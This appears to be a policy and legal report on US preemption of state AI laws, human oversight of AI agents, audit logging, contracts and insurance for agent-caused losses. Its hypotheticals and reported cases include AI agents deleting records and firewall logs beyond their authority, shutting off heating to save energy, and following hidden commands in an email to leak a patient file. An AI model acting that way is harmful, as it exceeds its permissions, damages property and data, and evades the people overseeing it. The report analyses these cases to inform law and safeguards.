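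Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. The Constitution makes valid federal statutes supreme, so Congress can expressly forbid states to regulate a subject. Even without an express ban, courts can find a state law preempted because it conflicts with a federal statute or because Congress meant federal law alone to govern the subject. Federal agency regulations can also preempt state law if Congress gave the agency the necessary power.

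A president's order directs federal officials and does not by itself change state law. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum telling state courts to comply with an international court's judgment about Mexican prisoners. The Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that the memorandum did not bind Texas.

President Trump's Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, targets state AI laws through lawsuits and federal funding. Broadband Breakfast reports that it told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge those laws in court. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving the federal broadband grant money left over after they have paid for new networks.

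The task force still has to persuade a judge that a state law is unconstitutional or conflicts with federal law. Congress has passed no general AI statute, so a state law has little to conflict with. In a letter written before Trump signed the order, Matsui (2025) expected the government to rely on the Constitution's Commerce Clause, which limits how far states can burden interstate trade. That argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the affected farmers were in other states (*National Pork Producers v. Ross*).

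The funding condition is also open to legal challenge. Congress can attach conditions to federal grants, but it must state them clearly enough for states to know what they are accepting. A state that lost broadband money could argue that Congress said nothing about AI laws when it created the program in 2021.

### What happened after the order

The Justice Department joined xAI in challenging Colorado's 2024 act. Colorado replaced the act before any court ruled on whether it was lawful, so the case set no precedent on federal power over state AI laws. The lawsuits probably contributed to the change, but they were not the only reason for it. Polis had expressed doubts about the act when he signed it, and the legislature had already postponed it.

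On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on its draft policy statement about AI accuracy. According to the draft, a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC replied that the Commission has no authority to preempt state law.

EPIC has the better argument about the statement itself, because a policy statement does not have the force of a regulation. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician who lost her arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug sued the manufacturer under state law. The Food and Drug Administration had declared that federal drug labeling rules preempted such suits, but the Supreme Court gave that declaration no weight. The Commission could still persuade a court that a particular state law forces companies to deceive consumers, which Section 5 forbids, but Colorado's new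 duty to tell tenants about screening software does not require any deception.

States have kept legislating. By June 2026 they were passing narrower bills on chatbots used by children, AI in employment, and catastrophic risks, according to Levy's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026).

### What the federal drafts would leave to the states

Congress could do what the executive order cannot. Three proposals draw the line in different places:

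| Proposal | What states could not regulate | What states would keep | Ordinary tort claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | The development of AI models, for three years | General laws and rules on deployment or use | Survive, except most claims against licensed auditors |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers' transparency, audits and incident reports on catastrophic risk | General laws, rules for deployers and users, and protection of minors | Probably survive as general law |
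| Senator Blackburn's draft, March 2026 | Matters on which state law conflicts with particular federal provisions | General laws, and stronger protections in some areas | Survive, alongside new claims |

#### The Great American AI Act

The proposed *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) would stop states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development includes training, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. The ban would end after three years unless Congress renewed it.

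The draft federal bill would most clearly preempt the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Mollenkamp reports in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* that a document from Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" them. The federal version might address harm from AI agents better, because it counts any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if no one is injured. Under that definition, OpenAI would have had to report the attack on Hugging Face.

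The rest of the freeze's scope is less clear. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expects courts to look at what a state law does in practice, whatever its wording. He relies on *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Federal law barred states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses, and the Supreme Court held that California's ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk was in effect such a rule. A state law on children's use of chatbots could fail in the same way if developers could comply only by retraining their models.

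Bullock thinks the freeze would almost certainly preempt both the Texas act and Colorado's new law. He seems right about the Texas bans on developing AI for certain purposes, but the draft expressly protects state rules on deployment and use. A landlord who sends a notice to applicants is using a finished product, so Colorado's duties for deployers should survive, although its documentation rules for developers might not.

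The freeze would matter more for tests like OpenAI's. A state would have to wait three years to require stronger sandboxes for unreleased models, because that would be regulating development. California's existing suit against OpenAI could continue because it relies on unfair competition and public nuisance laws that apply to every industry.

#### Would victims still be able to sue?

Under the draft, the freeze does not alter "any remedy existing under the common law of any State", so the furniture chain could still bring its negligence and product liability claims.

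Another part of the draft makes an exception for auditors. Large developers would have to hire licensed auditors to check how they manage catastrophic risks. If an audited model then caused a catastrophe, the auditor would be immune from almost every claim. Suppose an auditor carelessly approves a developer's safeguards, and the developer's AI agents later destroy $2 billion of property. The owners could sue the developer but not the auditor. People who suffered serious physical injuries could sue the auditor only with clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct.

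Even if a federal statute preserves state tort law, federal regulation may still block some tort suits. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver injured in a 1987 Accord argued that the car should have had an airbag. The federal car safety statute preserved common-law liability, but regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several safety devices. The Supreme Court held that the suit was barred because it conflicted with the regulators' decision. If federal regulators let AI developers choose among several ways to contain their models, a developer sued for not using one of them could make the same argument.

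#### Blackburn's draft and the FRONTIER Act

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released the Trump America AI Act as a discussion draft on March 18, 2026. It aims to create a single federal rulebook but would leave the states more room than the Great American AI Act would. Its general clause preserves "generally applicable law, such as a body of common law", according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability, Section 230* (2026). The firm advises companies not to assume they can abandon their state compliance programs.

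The draft would also add to tort law by letting victims sue developers for negligence, strict liability or broken warranties, even when the harm is purely financial. For example, if an AI agent sent a supplier's payment to the wrong company, the supplier would have a claim against the developer that ordinary product liability law often doesn't allow.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower version of their plan, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, independent audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the clause's targets, although the word "new" could suggest that existing laws would survive. Colorado's deployer duties and the landlord's liability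 for discrimination fall outside the three areas.

In September, Senate negotiators were drafting another bill that would override state AI laws, give developers a duty to design against catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models. They had not published any text (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). None of these proposals has become law, and the FRONTIER Act will lapse on January 3, 2027.

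### One national rule or fifty experiments?

A developer trains one model for the whole country. If California and New York required different safety tests before release, the developer would have to satisfy both, and the stricter state would in effect regulate everyone, even though voters elsewhere had no say. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors instead want what Trahan calls "a single, clear national standard" (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

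The federal government can also do some of this work better. Bullock points out that Illinois requires audits of frontier developers but gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them. Because the developers choose and pay their auditors, the auditors have a reason to be lenient. In California, xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only briefly, and the state has no realistic way to demand more. A federal agency with power to set minimum standards could require more detail.

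Yet Bullock opposes the June draft as written, because it would also block laws that states might otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029. AI agents changed a great deal in 2026, and a rule Congress wrote that June would have predated the Hugging Face attack. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement quoted by Mollenkamp that the draft would turn the current minimum into a maximum. The draft's audit requirements would also expire after three years, so unless Congress acted again, the country could lose federal audits just as the states regained their powers.

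Colorado's experience supports both sides of the debate over whether federal law should override state AI laws. Companies spent two years preparing for a law that never took effect, which is a drawback of letting states experiment. But Colorado also corrected what its own leaders saw as a mistake, without subjecting the other 49 states to the 2024 act. Congress would probably have found that harder, since it rarely revises a major technology law within two years.

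The best division seems to be national rules for training and testing frontier models and state rules for using them. A landlord can easily send different notices to applicants in Colorado and Texas, but a developer cannot sensibly train a separate model for each state. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to this division than the June draft because it replaces state rules only where it supplies federal ones. Some laws will still be hard to classify. If a state forbids AI agents from spending more than their users allow, a deployer might comply by putting a hard limit on the agent's payment card, or might need the developer to change the model.

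Democrats are set to control both chambers of Congress from January, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). On November 19, Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal rule and override weaker ones. This would answer Carson's objection, but developers could again face different requirements in every state that went further. Someone would also have to decide which law is more protective. For example, New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is stricter than the 15 days in the June draft, but the draft would make developers report many more incidents.

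## How much human oversight does the law require?

No general rule in the United States requires a person to approve each action before an AI agent takes it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act even lets two programs make a binding contract that nobody has reviewed. From January, Colorado will let a rejected tenant ask for a person to review the decision, but only after it has been made. The law requires advance approval only in particular fields. A brokerage firm, for example, needs it before emailing a stock recommendation to 30 customers. Other businesses decide for themselves how closely to supervise their AI agents. A court usually examines that choice only after an accident, when the victim claims that reasonable care required better supervision.

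Human oversight makes no difference to some claims. A store that owes a customer an $80 refund under its own policy must pay it whether a clerk or an AI agent refused the request, because breach of contract does not depend on carelessness. Oversight matters more in negligence cases and under rules that treat a decision differently if a person took a real part in it.

### California's test for human involvement

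California's privacy regulations contain the clearest such rule. They apply to technology that processes personal information and replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. A business meets the second description if it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. Under the text quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), human involvement requires a reviewer who does all of the following:

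1. Knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
2. Reviews and analyzes the output and any other relevant information.
3. Has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's board approved the regulations unanimously in July 2025, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. They took effect on January 1, 2026, but businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until January 1, 2027, to comply with this part. A significant decision gives or denies someone financial services, housing, education, work or health care. Businesses must tell people about the technology beforehand, explain its use on request and generally let them opt out.

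Suppose a warehouse company's AI agent ranks 200 job applicants and recommends 20 for interviews. A recruiter who sees only names and scores, then clicks "accept", has not analyzed the other relevant information. If she reads the applications but cannot add a 21st candidate in the system, she lacks the authority to change the decision. If nobody has explained what the scores measure, she can't interpret them. The law firm Ogletree Deakins advises that companies relying on human involvement must train reviewers and make sure they actively examine the material.

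The regulations set no minimum review time. A recruiter who approves 200 rankings in ten minutes has spent an average of three seconds on each, so it would be hard to show that she analyzed them. A regulator might also ask how often she disagreed with the software, although a low number could mean the software was good.

If the review is real, the tool falls outside the definition and the business avoids the notice and opt-out duties. This rewards careful review but also gives companies a reason to appoint a reviewer in name only. A company that keeps the decision automated can also avoid the opt-out duty by letting people appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the result. An employer whose recruiter carefully reads the top 20 applications might escape California's rules but still have duties in Colorado, where the law applies if the software materially influences the decision.

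Neither law would cover an ordinary store refund or the furniture chain's deleted records. California's test is a useful description of serious review, but it isn't a legal requirement for most of what AI agents do.

### What CISA and its partners recommend

On May 1, 2026, CISA, the National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain released guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), advises organizations to use AI agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. Many businesses already go beyond this advice. A refund agent, for example, is hard to call low-risk because it can move money.

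The agencies' more detailed recommendations start with permissions. In one example, an organization lets an AI agent install security patches and gives it broad write access to its files. An insider asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent applies the patch and deletes the logs, although the insider was not in the group allowed to make such changes. Narrower permissions would have blocked the deletion even if no one had noticed the request. The agencies also recommend using credentials that expire when a job ends and barring AI agents from changing their own privileges.

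Each AI agent should also have its own identity. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for logging in to online services, warns that when an AI agent uses a person's login, every audit log shows them as the same user. Suppose a clerk named Dana gives a refund agent her password, and $4,000 goes to the wrong account. The log shows only that "Dana" sent it, so neither she nor her employer can use it to prove whether she or the agent did.

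The agencies also want a person to approve actions that have a high impact or are difficult to reverse, such as deleting critical records. The people who design or run the system, not the AI agent, should decide which actions need approval. The hosting company that let its maintenance agent delete the furniture chain's records overnight did not follow this advice.

Operators also need to be able to interrupt an AI agent and undo its work. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA on incidents in training and testing, adds that companies should be able to block or terminate an agent's activity quickly. The agencies say their practices may also apply to deployers. They advise designing security on the expectation that AI agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses.

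Stopping an AI agent does not recover money it has already paid out. An agent that handles 1,000 refunds in an eight-hour day completes one about every 29 seconds. If a manager takes ten minutes to notice a fault and stop the agent, it will have issued about 20 refunds in that time. Holding each payment for an hour would give the manager time to cancel them.

### NIST's unfinished standards

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on February 17, 2026 (National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026)). The agency also planned sessions with people in finance, health care and education, according to the law firm Pillsbury. An earlier NIST project is adapting security controls to systems with one or several AI agents (Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity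 Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025)).

The work on identity is the most relevant to liability. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose linking each AI agent to the user whose authority it exercises, and each logged action to the agent that took it. Their draft is mostly questions for industry, including how to restrict an agent to the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do, and how to tie an agent's action to a human's authorization so that nobody can later deny the link.

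The project initially covers AI agents inside organizations and excludes external agents from untrusted sources, so it would not help Amazon identify a shopping agent sent by a customer. NIST continued the work in October with a blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

### How voluntary advice becomes evidence

In many states, a court can treat the violation of a safety statute as negligence in itself. Ignoring voluntary guidance does not have that effect, but a jury may still hear about it.

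In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), an 18-year-old broke his leg playing college football and lost it after a doctor put on a cast that was too tight. His lawyers showed the jury national accreditation standards for hospitals, state regulations and the hospital's own bylaws. Illinois's highest court held that this evidence could help the jury decide what precautions were feasible and what the hospital knew or should have known, but that it did not conclusively determine how much care the hospital owed.

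The furniture chain could use the May guidance in the same way. An expert would tell the jury that six government agencies had recommended human approval before an AI agent deletes critical records. If the accident happened in November, the host would have had six months to read that advice. The host could reply that the guidance is about cybersecurity and that no attacker was involved. But the agencies also discuss AI agents that misread instructions or cause damage unprompted.

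The host has a better answer to the advice that AI agents should do only low-risk work. If almost every company in an industry departs from a recommendation, a jury may doubt that reasonable care requires following it, though a whole industry can be careless. NIST's open questions also help defendants, because a company can hardly be at fault for failing in March 2026 to solve a problem on which government experts were still requesting ideas.

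A company's internal rules can count against it, as the hospital's bylaws did. If a store's manual requires a manager to approve large refunds and the store switches off that step during a busy week, the manual shows that the store knew of the risk and had a workable precaution.

Texas gives NIST's work a more direct legal effect. The state's Responsible AI Governance Act provides a defense to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's risk management profile for generative AI or a similar framework. Baker McKenzie expects the law to move toward requiring companies to govern, monitor and explain what their AI agents do, and advises building in approval points from the start.

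### What belongs in an audit log

The May guidance recommends recording an AI agent's prompts, tool calls, decisions and actions, along with changes to its identity and privileges. Booth and colleagues would also track where its instructions and data came from. For a $612 refund on a damaged armchair, a good log might contain this:

| Entry | Example | What it helps to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Refund agent 3, with the model version then in use | Whether software or an employee acted |
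| Authority | May refund up to $500 alone; the head of customer service set the limit on October 5 | Who chose the limit, and whether the agent kept to it |
| Information used | The customer's message and photo, the order, the current refund policy | Whether a false record or hidden command misled the agent |
| Actions | Found the order, calculated $612, asked for approval | Which step went wrong |
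| Approval | A named reviewer saw the photo and policy and approved after 2 minutes 40 seconds | Whether a person really reviewed the refund |
| Correction | None | Whether the store repaired any mistake |

The time a reviewer spent may be the best evidence of whether the review was genuine, but the agencies do not ask for it to be recorded. They recommend preventing AI agents from writing to their own logs and requiring a person's approval before any log is deleted. Either precaution would have saved the firewall logs in their example.

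Recording everything has drawbacks. The agencies warn that AI agents' logs can be enormous and repetitive, making important entries hard to find. A refund log also contains customers' personal information, so a thief who copied it would get much of the store's information about them.

Some businesses must keep particular records, as brokerage firms do for customer orders, but no general federal law requires an audit log for AI agents. Ferguson's remark that audit trails show what really happened applies only when a company has kept one. Once a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it must preserve relevant electronic records. If it then deletes them to deprive the other side of evidence, a federal judge may tell the jury to presume that they were unfavorable to the company. A company that never created a log does not face that penalty, but it may struggle to prove that it was careful.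 According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the AI AGENT Act would require real-time, auditable records from the consumer agents it covers.

### Do people catch the mistakes?

In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate advised people to review and approve what their AI agents do. NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that too many approval requests cause "consent fatigue", in which users click "allow" to keep the work moving. It compares this to a known attack on login systems, in which a criminal with a stolen password sends the victim repeated confirmation requests until the victim accepts one. People can follow both agencies' advice by reserving approval for the actions that matter.

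NIST gives no figures, but Anthropic has published some about Claude Code, its AI agent for programmers. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent proceed without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among users who had completed around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Many seem to have switched from approving each step to watching the work. That may be reasonable for code, which a programmer can usually restore, but it is less suitable for payments.

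Anthropic has also reported that Claude Code's users approve 93 percent of the permission requests they see. Most of those requests may deserve approval, so the figure doesn't prove users are careless. To measure carelessness, a researcher has to deliberately include some wrong answers and count how many people accept them.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that usually told them when to act. The instruments were always right. When the aid failed to mention an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without an aid. When the aid recommended something the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

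Experts make the same mistake. Dratsch and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced were right 82 percent of the time when it was correct and 46 percent when it was wrong. Knowing how to interpret the output, the first part of California's test, helps but does not make a reviewer reliable. Neither experiment tested people approving an AI agent's actions, so the percentages may not apply to a refund desk.

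The reviewer may also take the blame. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators blamed her inattention but also criticized Uber for failing to guard against the complacency that automation produces. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. A company that assigns one tired employee to supervise an AI agent may expose that employee to blame without making anyone safer.

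Businesses might rely less on reviewers if they could choose an AI agent with a good safety record, but developers publish little that would help them choose. *Governance & Regulation*, an online survey of research on AI agents, cites the 2025 AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues (2026), as evidence. The index covers 30 widely used AI agents and records 45 types of information about each, from public sources and developers' replies. It lists no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 agents, and nothing on testing by outsiders for 23. Only four of the 13 agents with the most autonomy came with safety evaluations of the agent itself.

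A developer may have run tests without publishing them. But a deployer that asked for the results and received none would have a harder time arguing that it had good reason to supervise the product so lightly.

### A refund agent with 1,000 cases a day

Suppose an online store's AI agent decides 1,000 refund requests a day. Fifty are for more than $500 and average $900, while the other 950 average $80. The agent gets 2 percent of cases wrong regardless of size, which is 19 small mistakes and one large one. A reviewer needs three minutes to read the request, the order and the policy. The store could supervise the agent in three ways:

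| Design | Cases a person checks | Reviewer time per day | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every case | 1,000, before the decision takes effect | 50 hours | A named person's decision on each case |
| Approve cases above $500 | 50, before the decision takes effect | 2.5 hours | A named person's decision on 50 cases; the agent's log and the $500 rule for the rest |
| Check a random sample | 50, afterwards | 2.5 hours | An estimate of the error rate, but no advance approval of any case |

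Approving every case would take 50 hours of work a day, slightly more than seven people could do in seven-hour shifts. If the store assigns one person, she has about 25 seconds for each case. The log would then show 1,000 human approvals, with timestamps suggesting that most of them were not real reviews. A plaintiff's lawyer could use that record against the store more effectively than an honest policy of checking 50 cases properly.

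Under the $500 rule, the reviewer sees only one of the day's 20 mistakes, but that one accounts for $900 of the $2,420 at stake. The AI agent could accidentally get around the rule by splitting a $900 refund into two payments of $450, so the limit should apply to each customer's total. The store should also send large refusals to the reviewer. A wrongful refusal costs the store nothing at first, so it may be tempted to check only payments, but then the review would protect only the store's money.

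A random sample of 50 will contain one of the 20 mistakes on average, and on more than a third of days it will contain none. By the time a reviewer finds a mistake, the AI agent has already paid or refused the customer. Sampling is much better at revealing a general failure. If a software update raises the error rate to 20 percent, the chance that the first day's sample contains no mistakes is less than 1 in 50,000. The $500 rule would miss the problem if the update affected only small refunds.

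Using the $500 rule and the sample together takes five hours a day. Reviewing everything would take another 45 hours, which costs $1,350 at $30 an hour. If reviewers catch 80 percent of the small mistakes, they prevent $1,216 in losses, which is less than the extra review costs. At an error rate of 4 percent, they would prevent $2,432, and full review would be worth the cost. This calculation combines the store's losses with its customers', whereas negligence law is concerned with harm to other people. But a court weighing the cost of supervision against the risk would also need to know the error rate. Of the three designs, the sample is the cheapest way to measure it across all 1,000 cases.

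## Who bears the loss after contracts and insurance?

Even a well-supervised AI agent will sometimes cause a loss. A court decides which company owes the injured person money, but someone else may end up paying. A contract may let the company recover the money from a supplier, or an insurer may pay on its behalf. If the company has no such contract or insurance and can't afford the judgment, the injured person bears the loss despite winning the case.

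### What customers agree to

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make users responsible for what their Dots do on their behalf, including purchases. Users must set appropriate limits, review what their Dots do and promptly report payment errors to their bank or payment provider. In the case of the $1,400 hotel room, the user could report the charge and find that the bank owes them nothing.

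Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) also make the user responsible for "all Actions" and warn against relying on an action without independently confirming its accuracy. Such confirmation is hard when the action is a non-refundable booking.

The table compares those terms with OpenAI's consumer *Terms of Use* (2026), its standard business agreement and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's costs if a third party makes a claim.

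| Terms | Claims the provider indemnifies | Claims the customer indemnifies | Most the provider owes the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumers | None | None, if the user is an individual | 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is more |
| Anthropic, consumers | None | Any arising from the customer's use | Six months' payments or $100, whichever is more |
| OpenAI, businesses | Intellectual property | Those about the customer's content, the applications it builds or its breaches of the agreement | 12 months' payments |
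| Anthropic, businesses | Intellectual property | Those about the customer's inputs or prohibited uses | 12 months' fees |

After a year of paying $20 a month for a Dot, a customer could recover at most $240 from OpenAI for the hotel room, and would first have to show that OpenAI was liable. The indemnities for business customers are also limited. The provider may cover the claim if an AI agent copies a photographer's picture into an advertisement, but its indemnity doesn't apply if the agent deletes the photographer's archive.

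Customers get even less protection when they try beta services. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability for these services to $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is lower. OpenAI accepts no liability for them under its business agreement.

OpenAI's cap on liability to businesses does not apply to gross negligence (extreme carelessness) or willful misconduct. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) found the same exceptions in the terms in use in August. Anthropic's cap has no such exception, but it applies only as far as the law permits. California's highest court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025) that a contract cannot limit damages for willful injury. Businesses can usually cap their liability to each other for ordinary negligence, which is the more likely complaint about an AI agent.

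Providers have started to mention AI agents in their terms. According to ConductAtlas, Google Cloud changed its terms in October 2026 so that customers must also indemnify Google for breaches involving AI agents.

Large buyers can negotiate terms that a small business clicking "I agree" will not get. OpenAI's agreement for federal agencies, for example, requires no indemnity from the customer, and its liability cap does not apply to death or personal injury caused by OpenAI's negligence.

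OpenAI and Anthropic also send most disputes with business customers to arbitration, which is usually private. Courts may therefore publish few decisions on how these terms apply to AI agents.

### Why the terms do not bind a stranger

A contract can take away rights only from people who agreed to it. When a business agrees to be "responsible for all activity" under its account, that term allocates responsibility only between the business and the provider. A person injured by the AI agent did not agree to the term, so they can sue the provider for the full loss if they can prove negligence or a defect.

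The terms can still be evidence in that lawsuit. A developer may cite them to show that it told the deployer to supervise the agent. Some victims are also bound by their own contracts, as the furniture chain is by its agreement with the hosting company.

The pending AI LEAD Act would restrict liability waivers in developers' contracts with deployers.

### A $2 million flood

Suppose a property management company uses an AI agent to run the heating in an office building. The company pays the agent's developer $100,000 a year under a contract that caps the developer's liability at one year's fees. On a freezing night, the agent turns off the heating to save energy. A pipe bursts, and water ruins $2 million of equipment in the laboratory next door, which has no contract with either company.

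The laboratory sues the manager and proves negligence by showing that nobody had set a minimum temperature. The manager then asks the developer to contribute, but the developer may refuse to pay even $100,000. It can argue that it supplied the software "as is", or that money the manager owes a third party is consequential loss, which such contracts usually exclude.

The table is based on three assumptions: the developer pays the full $100,000, any insurance recovery reduces the insurer's cost only after the laboratory has its money, and the manager has no other debts.

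| Manager's finances | Insurer bears | Manager bears | Developer bears | Laboratory bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay everything, no insurance | $0 | $1.9 million | $100,000 | $0 |
| Has $600,000, no insurance | $0 | $600,000 | $100,000 | $1.3 million |
| Has $600,000 and a $1 million policy | $1 million | $600,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Has $600,000 and a $2 million policy | $1.9 million | $0 | $100,000 | $0 |
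| Has $600,000 and a $2 million policy that excludes AI | $0 | $600,000 | $100,000 | $1.3 million |

The developer pays the same amount in every row, so the cap protects it equally whether the manager is rich or bankrupt. How much the laboratory recovers depends almost entirely on the manager's insurance.

The laboratory could recover more by suing the developer as well. If a jury assigns the developer 30 percent of the blame, its share is $600,000, and the cap does not reduce what it owes the laboratory. But if the laboratory collects the whole $2 million from the manager, as some states allow, the manager would ask the developer for its $600,000 share, and the developer would reply that their contract caps its liability at $100,000.

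An indemnity could eliminate the developer's cost. If the manager had built the heating agent itself on OpenAI's model, OpenAI could ask the manager to cover the laboratory's claim under the clause on customer applications. The cap doesn't apply to that clause, so the manager could have to pay the full $2 million. The manager would have a reasonable defense, because courts often require clear wording before they make one company pay for another's negligence.

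If the manager had taken reasonable care, it would owe the laboratory nothing in negligence. The manager's liability insurer would pay no damages either, because liability insurance covers only what the policyholder legally owes. The laboratory would then need its own property insurance. If the property insurer paid the claim, it would usually take over the laboratory's right to sue and might use it against the developer.

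### Which policy might pay

General liability insurance covers claims for bodily injury, damage to tangible property and a few other wrongs, such as defamation. The flood fits well, but the furniture chain's deleted records do not, because electronic data is not tangible property under the standard policy form. The host could therefore lose in court on the theory that the records were property and still have no coverage under this policy.

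The host would do better with technology errors and omissions insurance, a form of professional liability insurance for companies whose software or services cause losses to clients. Cyber insurance mainly covers hacking and data breaches, and often the cost of restoring data. This coverage should suit the clinic whose AI agent sent a patient's file to a stranger because of hidden text in an email. It may not help the host, because some policies require a security failure, and the maintenance agent had permission to delete files.

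Chubb, an insurer, advises clients to ask which of their policies would cover their largest AI losses, and lists crime, employment and media insurance among the policies to check. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* warns of "gap risk" because insurers are narrowing AI cover separately in each type of policy.

The flood could fall into such a gap if a hacker's hidden command had caused it. The general liability insurer might call it a cyberattack and refer the manager to the cyber insurer, which might refuse because cyber policies commonly exclude property damage. AIUC, an AI insurance startup, expects such disputes in a report described in Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. The insurers may also disagree about fault, with the business blaming the developer and the developer blaming the business for setting up the agent badly.

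### The exclusions that began in 2026

Most older policies didn't mention AI, so by default they covered AI-related losses of an insured type. That began to change in January 2026, when the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard forms for US insurers, released three optional exclusions for generative AI.

The broadest exclusion, CG 40 47, removes general liability coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). A narrower form, in Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes coverage only for personal and advertising injury. Under that form, the manager would still be covered for the flood, but a company whose AI agent defamed a competitor would not be covered for the defamation.

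Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion* quotes the definition, which covers a machine-learning system with "the ability to create content or responses". The heating agent wrote nothing that mattered to the laboratory, so the manager could argue that the exclusion applies only to text and images. The insurer has the better reading, because the definition depends on what the model can do, and a language model can create content even when it is controlling a boiler. But courts interpret unclear exclusions against the insurer, so the manager has some chance. The exclusion would not apply if an ordinary programmable thermostat had caused the same flood.

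State regulators have mostly let insurers exclude AI damage from corporate policies. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an April 2026 report that state commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of requests for these exclusions. That figure doesn't show how many businesses now have such an exclusion in their policy.

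Other insurers have kept AI cover but reduced it. Assured (2026), commenting on a Financial Times report, says that QBE and Beazley are adding sublimits (lower caps within a policy) to their cyber insurance. The early sublimits apply to unauthorized use of a company's AI systems and fines for misusing AI. Assured thinks the report was too negative.

### Policies written for AI agents

A few specialists sell the cover that general insurers are removing. Armilla AI (2026) offers a separate AI liability policy that covers autonomous agents, with a limit of up to $25 million per organization. Underwriters at Lloyd's of London, the specialist insurance market, back the policy. The maximum limit would be ample for the flood if the policy covers physical damage, which a buyer would need to check. Agent Insured's *Armilla and the Lloyd's Coverholder Model* says that Armilla tests a system before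 insuring it and does not accept medical diagnosis or mental health products. Utah's prescription trials might therefore have trouble getting this cover.

In February 2026, Armilla and the insurer Chaucer combined an AI policy with cyber and technology cover, according to Agent Insured. The package sets out in advance which part pays, so a customer should not have to wait while two insurers argue. Insure Your Agent, a website about this market, reports that HSB, part of the reinsurer Munich Re, launched AI liability insurance for small and medium-sized businesses in March.

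AIUC sells insurance together with a technical standard and audits. Fortune (2025) reports that its auditors try to make an AI agent fail, leak data or act dangerously, and that the premium reflects how safe the system is. In February 2026, the voice AI company ElevenLabs became the first customer insured under a policy based on the standard, according to Insure Your Agent.

### Can premiums make AI agents safer?

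Insurers have improved safety before. HSB started as the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company in 1866, when boilers often exploded. It inspected the boilers it insured, which gave factory owners a reason to maintain them.

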